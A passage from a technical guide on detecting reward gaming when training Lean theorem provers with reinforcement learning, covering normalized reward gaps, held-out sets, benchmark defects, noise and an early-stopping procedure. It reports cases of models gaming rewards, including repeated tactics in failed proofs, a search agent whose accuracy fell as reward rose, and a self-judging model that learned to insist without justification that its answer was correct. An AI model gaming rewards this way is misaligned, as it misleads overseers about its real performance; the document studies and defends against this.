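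**Loss of diversity.** With ordinary GRPO, He and colleagues' prover generated fewer and fewer different proofs per step throughout training. They reproduced the effect in a small artificial task with 128 possible actions and no auxiliary reward. In that task, pass@k improved for every k they tested at the difficulty used in training, but pass@32 got worse when they counted only the rarer, better actions as successes. A team should therefore compare pass@k on easy and hard theorems separately.

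Lower diversity is not necessarily harmful. Kim and Yun's combined reward made the model's choices more predictable (lower entropy) than either reward alone did, but it also gave the best miniF2F result for STP-Lean.

**Learning that does not transfer.** He et al. went through their training theorems only once, so every theorem was new when the prover attempted it. In such a run, a rising training pass rate cannot come from memorizing earlier attempts at the same theorems. If held-out results stay flat, the held-out theorems may differ in kind from the training theorems. He et al. found results on miniF2F inconsistent, probably for this reason, and mainly used held-out theorems from the same sources as the training data.

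### Normalizing the gap

The simplest measure of divergence is the difference between the auxiliary reward and the pass rate, but its size depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward. Suppose a prover earns 1 point per valid tactic. If its average reward rises from 4 to 6 points while its pass rate rises from 0.20 to 0.24, the difference grows by 1.96. If each valid tactic earned half a point, the difference would grow by only 0.96 for the same attempts.

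The size of the gap at the start of training is also weak evidence of gaming, because adding a constant to every attempt's reward does not change GRPO's advantages. In one run in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a language model read the citations to compute the reward. It scored the untrained model at 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731. The team informally expected gaming, but the run ended level with the runs trained on the exact reward.

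A better measure starts from zero and expresses both changes in standard deviations:

z_A = (A_t − A_0)/σ_A

z_K = (K_t − K_0)/σ_K

normalized gap = z_A − z_K

A_0 and K_0 are the starting model's mean auxiliary reward and pass rate, and A_t and K_t are the same quantities at a later checkpoint. σ_A and σ_K are the standard deviations across the starting model's attempts at the same theorem, averaged over a fixed set of theorems.

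In the example, let σ_A be 2.5. If the model starts with a pass rate of 20 per cent on every theorem, σ_K is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. Then z_A is 0.8, z_K is 0.1 and the gap is 0.7. Changing the number of points a tactic earns doesn't change these three values.

Some gap is normal because the two signals never agree perfectly. Let ρ be the correlation between auxiliary reward and verdict among the starting model's attempts at the same theorem. If imperfect correlation were the only problem, z_K would be roughly ρz_A. With ρ = 0.4, that is 0.32, or a pass rate of about 33 per cent. The observed rate is 24 per cent, which leaves about 9 percentage points unexplained. This baseline is approximate because the verdict is either 0 or 1 and the correlation can weaken during training.

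The measure is hard to interpret on very difficult theorems. At a starting pass rate of 0.1 per cent, σ_K is about 0.03, so a gain of one percentage point counts as roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Easy and hard theorems therefore need separate plots. Small evaluations can also give unreliable results. At the end of the first sufficiency run in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the raw gap was 0.458 on the eight-case evaluation used during training but 0.273 on the full set of 96.

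### Where the evidence conflicts

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether accepting wrong answers is worse than rejecting correct ones. Rewards that scored too high did more damage in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, but the paper cites Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), who added random errors to the checking of school mathematics problems and found wrongful rejections more harmful. The type of error may explain the difference, because a model can learn to exploit a consistent flaw, while random acceptances give it no particular behaviour to repeat. For a prover, a recurring loophole would then be more worrying than occasional false acceptances, but time-outs that reject correct proofs could also do harm.

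Results are also mixed on whether including true success in the reward prevents a decline. Zhao and colleagues' video-editing agent got worse on one task despite such a reward, while Kim and Yun's combined reward never gave a worse final result than rewarding the verdict alone. The agent could earn more reward by taking further actions. Kim and Yun's provers earned no positive credit in failed attempts, which may be the more important difference.

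Lean projects provide only partial examples of the six patterns. Wang and colleagues saw a sudden jump, but in the recorded pass rate, not an auxiliary reward. Ji and colleagues saw training results improve without a matching held-out gain, and He and colleagues saw pass@k fall. Neither case appears to involve gaming. Bailey and colleagues and *CompassPlay* demonstrated gaming, but by a model that invents practice theorems.

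Kim and Yun do not report tactic reward separately for successful and failed proof attempts, so their results do not show whether either prover gamed it. Their curves are also unlikely to show auxiliary reward falling while proofs increase, because the tactic score mostly follows the pass rate.

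## Held-out theorems and early stopping

The most dependable way to notice a decline in the prover's performance is to test it on held-out theorems. With early stopping, the team ends the run or returns to an earlier checkpoint once the pass rate on those theorems stops rising.

### Why the training pass rate is not enough

A prover's reward usually includes whether the kernel accepts its proof. Training therefore favours anything that raises the pass rate on the training theorems, including exploiting faults in particular statements and, if theorems recur, repeating proofs the model has already found. These gains may not carry over to new theorems.

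Teams also tend to choose training theorems by difficulty. Ji and colleagues kept statements that their starting model proved in one to four of eight attempts, which left 3,800 theorems for one model and 1,700 for another. A set like this contains few theorems that the model almost always proves, so it is poorly suited to detecting when the model is forgetting easy proofs.

The filter is also noisy. A theorem that the model proves 5 per cent of the time has a 34 per cent chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If that happens, it enters the set with a recorded rate of at least 12.5 per cent, which will probably fall when the team measures it again, even though the model hasn't changed. Theorems that the model usually proves can enter through bad luck, and their rates will probably rise. The team should therefore measure the starting pass rate again after filtering.

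### Building a held-out set

The simplest source of held-out theorems is the training collection. He and colleagues, for example, set aside 200 theorems from the same sources as their training data.

If the collection contains near-duplicates, a random split can put variants of the same theorem on both sides. For example, moving the line in `shifted_line` down by 4 units instead of 3 gives a formally new theorem with the same three-tactic proof. The team should group such variants and put each group entirely on one side of the split. Replacing variable names and numbers with placeholders before comparing statements finds the simplest copies. Comparing the problems in ordinary language finds others, because two Lean translations of the same problem can look quite different. This matters for data like that of Ji and colleagues, who used a language model to translate problems from NuminaMath,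 a large collection that includes many competition problems. The public benchmarks draw on some of the same competitions.

The next task is to find faulty statements. Lean gives every arithmetic expression a value, so 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is also 0 in the natural numbers. A statement that ignores these conventions can be false or much easier to prove than intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for such hazards, counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. The programs raised 4,833 warnings on 13 versions of five benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 partly overlapping problems. Only 398 warnings came with a machine-checkable certificate of a defect, so a person has to judge most of the rest.

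A prover team can run two further tests with the tools it already has. It can have the prover attempt each theorem's negation, since a proof of the negation shows that the statement is false. It can also run a few automatic tactics on each theorem. If a single tactic proves a theorem, that is a reason to read the statement but not to delete it automatically, since the set also needs some genuinely easy theorems.

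How the team stores the statements also matters, because benchmarks commonly end each one with `sorry`. This adds the unproved theorem to Lean's environment, where other code can use it as if it were proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which declares a theorem without making it available to other code.

The set should cover several levels of difficulty, which the team can measure by having the starting model attempt each theorem 32 times. Easy theorems reveal forgetting, and the success rate on theorems of medium difficulty usually responds fastest to training. Theorems that the model has never proved show whether it is learning anything new. Each level needs its own success curve. In one configuration that *Compile to Compress* (2026) tested on miniF2F, the prover solved 99 per cent of the easiest group, 92 per cent of the middle group and 11 per cent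 of the hardest, so almost all the room for improvement was in the hardest group.

The team needs two separate held-out sets. It uses the selection set at every checkpoint to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep, and the reporting set only once, on the chosen checkpoint. Some benchmarks have a similar separation because their problems are private. For example, Epoch AI describes ProofBench, a Lean benchmark whose leaderboard uses 100 unpublished problems.

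### The public benchmarks

The 488-problem MiniF2F benchmark no longer separates the strongest systems. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover proved 243 of the 244 test problems, and *MechMath* (2026) reports 242 for its own system. Smaller provers still have room to improve. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proves 84.6 per cent within 32 attempts, according to *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026).

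The benchmark exists in many versions, and papers often do not state which one they used. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked seven versions and found between 0 and 13 proven defects in each. The problems may also have been in a prover's training data. *Pythagoras-Prover* introduces a companion set that alters each of the 244 test statements, including their numbers and variables. A much lower score on the altered set could mean that a prover has memorized the originals, although some alterations may make a problem harder.

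**ProofNet** has 371 undergraduate-level problems and is far from saturated. LongCat-Flash-Prover solves 47.3 per cent of the test set within 32 attempts, according to Wizwand's *theorem proving*, a web page that collects benchmark results. The main concern is translation quality, since some statements are weaker than the exercises they represent. Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured lower pass rates after correction, so scores on the corrected version, ProofNet#, are not comparable with scores on the original.

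PutnamBench has gone from almost unsolved to solved in two years. The original paper, *PutnamBench*, contained 640 theorems. Tsoukalas (2024), one of the benchmark's creators, announced that the provers they tried had solved only one in Lean. The benchmark has since grown to 672 theorems, and Logical Intelligence's page *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system had solved all of them by August 2026.

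That run cost about $50,000 and used an average of 2,538 Lean checks per problem, so it doesn't show what a small prover can do in 32 attempts. *Compile to Compress* reports that a prover with about 32 billion parameters solved 110 of 660 problems, while one with about 8 billion solved 25. Most of the benchmark is therefore too hard to measure the smaller prover's progress.

Logical Intelligence also corrected 28 statements that did not match the English problems. The dataset now includes these corrections, so older scores refer to slightly different theorems. About 60 per cent of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and the benchmark separates the two, according to Trishul Lab's *PutnamBench* page. Scores can also vary with whether a prover receives the answer or has to find it, so a team has to use the same task throughout.

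Tsoukalas and the benchmark's other creators planned to withhold formal proofs to keep them out of training data, but published informal solutions can still be included. This contamination affects reported results more than the choice of checkpoint, because every checkpoint can benefit if the starting model was trained on a solution. The effect of near-duplicates in the reinforcement-learning data, however, grows during the run and can favor later checkpoints.

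The newer FATE benchmark covers abstract and commutative algebra at three levels of difficulty. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that popular open provers solve about 50, 3 and 0 per cent of the problems at these levels. The easiest level would suit a small prover. For much stronger systems, Lean hosts a leaderboard of hard problems that accepts new submissions and checks solutions with comparator.

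### How much noise to expect

Suppose a prover solves 60 per cent of 244 theorems. If these are a random sample from a much larger collection, the standard error of the estimate for the whole collection is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 244) = 3.1 percentage points.

The true rate could therefore easily be 55 or 65 per cent. But this figure greatly overstates the noise between two checkpoints tested on the same theorems, because an unusually easy or hard selection affects both scores. On a fixed set, the only noise comes from sampling the attempts. With n theorems, m attempts at each and a success probability p that differs between theorems, the standard error of the mean pass rate is

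√(average of p(1 − p) / (n × m)).

Let p be a model's chance of proving a given theorem in one attempt. The average of p(1 − p) is often small, because many theorems are either easy or nearly impossible for the model. If the average is 0.1, then with 32 attempts at each of 244 theorems, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.1 / 7,808), or 0.36 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is √2 times as large, about 0.5 points.

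The same 7,808 attempts are less informative if we count only whether each theorem was proved at least once. Suppose 20 of the theorems have a 50 per cent chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, and the outcome for the rest is practically certain. The number of theorems proved then has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25) = 2.2, or 0.9 percentage points. This is similar to the spread in Kim and Yun's evaluations, where most standard deviations on miniF2F lie between 0.2 and 1 point. The mean pass rate over all attempts is therefore better for choosing checkpoints.

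### Paired comparison

A paired comparison starts with the difference in pass rate between two checkpoints on each theorem. Suppose the later checkpoint's pass rate is 1.5 points lower on average, and the differences on individual theorems have a standard deviation of 15 points. If sampling noise gives the average difference a standard error of 0.5 points, the fall is about three standard errors, so the model has almost certainly become worse at these 244 theorems.

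It is less certain that the prover has become worse at theorems in general. The standard error for that wider claim is 15/√244, or about 1 point, so the fall is only 1.6 standard errors. Testing more theorems would reduce all of this uncertainty, while making more attempts at each theorem would reduce only the part that comes from sampling the attempts.

If each theorem has just one result, solved or unsolved, the team can count the theorems that changed. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports such a count for a coding agent. Of 100 shared tasks, 18 went from failure to success after reinforcement learning and 1 went from success to failure. If training had no effect, each of the 19 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction. A split at least this uneven would then occur less than once in 10,000 cases, while one at least as uneven as 11 to 8 would occur about 65 per cent of the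 time.

### The best of many checkpoints

Picking the checkpoint with the highest score favours checkpoints whose scores were raised by chance. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. That is about half a point when the standard error is 0.36 points, and about 13 points on a test of 36 questions with a success rate near 50 per cent. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500.

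The team needs a reporting set of new theorems because the chosen checkpoint may happen to suit the theorems used to choose it. New attempts at those same theorems would correct only for luck in sampling.

### A stopping procedure

The following procedure adapts ordinary early stopping to a prover trained with auxiliary reward. The numbers are untested suggestions for a selection set of 244 theorems.

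1. Before training, choose the selection and reporting sets, and measure the starting model on the selection set.
2. Every 100 steps, save a checkpoint with its optimizer state and make 32 attempts at each selection theorem.
3. Calculate the mean pass rate, and apply the strict check to a sample of the successes.
4. If the rate is at least 0.5 points above the best so far, record the checkpoint as the new best.
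5. After three evaluations in a row without a new best, stop and return to the best checkpoint. This number of evaluations is called the patience.
6. Inspect the run for gaming: split the auxiliary reward by outcome, count useless tactics and read the failures that earned most.
7. Repair the auxiliary reward, reduce its weight λ or switch it off, then resume from the best checkpoint.
8. When another round brings no improvement, measure the best checkpoint once on the reporting set.

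The threshold of 0.5 points is one standard error of the difference between two checkpoints. Slow progress can still count, because each checkpoint is compared with the last recorded best. Without noise, a prover that improves by 0.3 points per evaluation passes the threshold at every second evaluation.

Under plain GRPO, reducing λ in step 7 has almost no effect on groups where every attempt fails, so switching the auxiliary reward off is safer there.

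Evaluation adds proportionally more attempts to a small run than to a large one. An evaluation with 7,808 attempts is slightly smaller than one of Ren and colleagues' training batches, so it would add about 1 per cent to the attempts in a run like theirs. A single evaluation would add about 20 per cent to one pass through Kim and Yun's 10,000 examples with four attempts at each. A small run therefore needs fewer evaluations or fewer attempts in each, and a higher threshold to allow for the greater noise.

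### Ten invented checkpoints

In this example, a prover earns auxiliary reward for valid tactics. The last column counts evaluations since the last new best.

| Step | Mean auxiliary reward | Held-out pass rate | Best so far | Evaluations without a new best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.34 | 31.0% | 31.0% | 0 |
| 200 | 0.41 | 33.2% | 33.2% | 0 |
| 300 | 0.47 | 34.9% | 34.9% | 0 |
| 400 | 0.52 | 34.6% | 34.9% | 1 |
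| 500 | 0.58 | 36.1% | 36.1% | 0 |
| 600 | 0.65 | 36.4% | 36.1% | 1 |
| 700 | 0.73 | 35.7% | 36.1% | 2 |
| 800 | 0.81 | 34.2% | 36.1% | 3: stop |
| 600, after repair | 0.49 | 36.9% | 36.9% | 0 |
| 700, after repair | 0.51 | 37.8% | 37.8% | 0 |

A team with a patience of one would have stopped at step 400 because of a dip smaller than the noise. Step 600 scores only 0.3 points higher than step 500, so the procedure keeps the earlier checkpoint. By step 800 the pass rate is 1.9 points below the best, nearly four standard errors, while the auxiliary reward has risen at every evaluation.

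The team returns to step 500, losing 300 training steps but no proofs. It finds that failed attempts contain more and more repeated tactics, so it stops giving credit for repeats and resumes training. The mean auxiliary reward starts lower because repeats no longer count. At step 700, the repaired run is 2.1 points ahead of the original.

### A search agent that got worse before it collapsed

Verma trained a language model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was the F1 overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, plus a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, minus penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. The gold signal was exact match, the share of held-out questions where the model's answer exactly matched the correct one.

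Average exact match fell from about 26.8 per cent at step 500 to about 19.9 per cent at step 1,000, although the training score had risen to about 0.50. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with responses growing until they reached the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. The book's text dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but its table shows that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. A team watching held-out results would therefore have had at least 300 steps' warning.

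F1 had a weight of 1 in this reward, so a term for correctness did not prevent the decline. Verma's repair was to make the other terms depend on it:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (other terms),

where σ is the logistic function. When F1 is 0, the other terms count for nothing, and when F1 is 1, they count at 73 per cent of their value. Verma reports that the gaming then stopped.

For a prover whose verdict is 0 or 1, the equivalent is to give auxiliary reward only for accepted proofs, as Ji and colleagues did with their bonuses. But the model then gets no signal from theorems it never proves.

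A decline in held-out performance is not enough to show that the auxiliary reward caused it. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) trained the search component of a question-answering system on outcomes alone, and accuracy on 1,000 fixed development questions still fell.

| Measure | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 27.0% | 30.9% | 26.0% | 21.8% | 19.2% |
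| Runs without a search | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Runs with a final answer | 64.8% | 78.8% | 49.9% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The procedure above would have stopped this run at step 500 and returned to step 200. The share of runs with a final answer would have been misleading, because it recovered to almost 100 per cent just as the system stopped searching.

### Stopping leaves the weakness in place

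Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics with a reward that came from an evaluator model rather than from the known answers. The evaluator received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". In the main experiments, the model being trained was its own evaluator.

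At first, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent and stayed close to that of a model trained on the true answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Solutions became formulaic: they repeated the final result many times and insisted without justification that the answer had to be correct.

Rentschler and Roberts write that stopping on validation accuracy can avoid the collapse but does not fix the underlying vulnerability. The evaluator still rewards empty assurances, so further training against it could lead to the same collapse. Averaging over four evaluators smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse.

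Giving the evaluator the correct answer in a small share of training prompts was more effective. Accuracy remained stable when 10 per cent of prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1 per cent did. A prover team that uses a learned judge could put the kernel's verdict into some of the judge's prompts. It is unknown whether such a small share would be enough, because judging partial proofs differs from judging answers to school problems.

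### What prover teams do

Published prover runs rarely use held-out results to choose a checkpoint. Kim and Yun report only final checkpoints, and Ji and colleagues validate on a sample of their training data. Wang and colleagues returned to step 80, but they did so because of a surge in the training pass rate.

Reporting the final checkpoint avoids the bias from picking the best of many, but it underestimates what the method can achieve if held-out success peaked earlier. The comparison between two rewards can then depend on the length of the run, since success may peak sooner with one reward than with the other.

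### Gains that come later

Stopping early can forfeit later progress. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a possible case, in which a question-answering agent was trained for 1,000 steps. Success in the training batches showed no steady upward trend in the second half of the run. But between steps 850 and 1,000, the share of questions in one category that the agent answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts rose from 78 to 81 per cent. Each training batch contained only two problems with eight attempts each, too few to reveal a moderate gain.

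If the three-point rise was real, a team that relied on the batch results might have stopped too early. The example is mainly a reason to use a more precise metric, but it is also a reason to plot pass@k on hard theorems beside the mean pass rate and check both before ending a run.

Waiting to stop training can also do harm. *OpenThoughts-Agent* describes a run in which the reward levelled off while the agent's conversations kept getting longer, until the agent overextended itself.

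Karwowski and colleagues' rule must stop training without measuring true reward, but a prover team can save its best checkpoint and continue training, so waiting only uses more computation. A team that expects a temporary dip, for example while the model learns a new output format, can use a longer patience early in the run. A team that has already stopped can resume from both the last checkpoint and the best one, then compare the two branches after a few evaluations.
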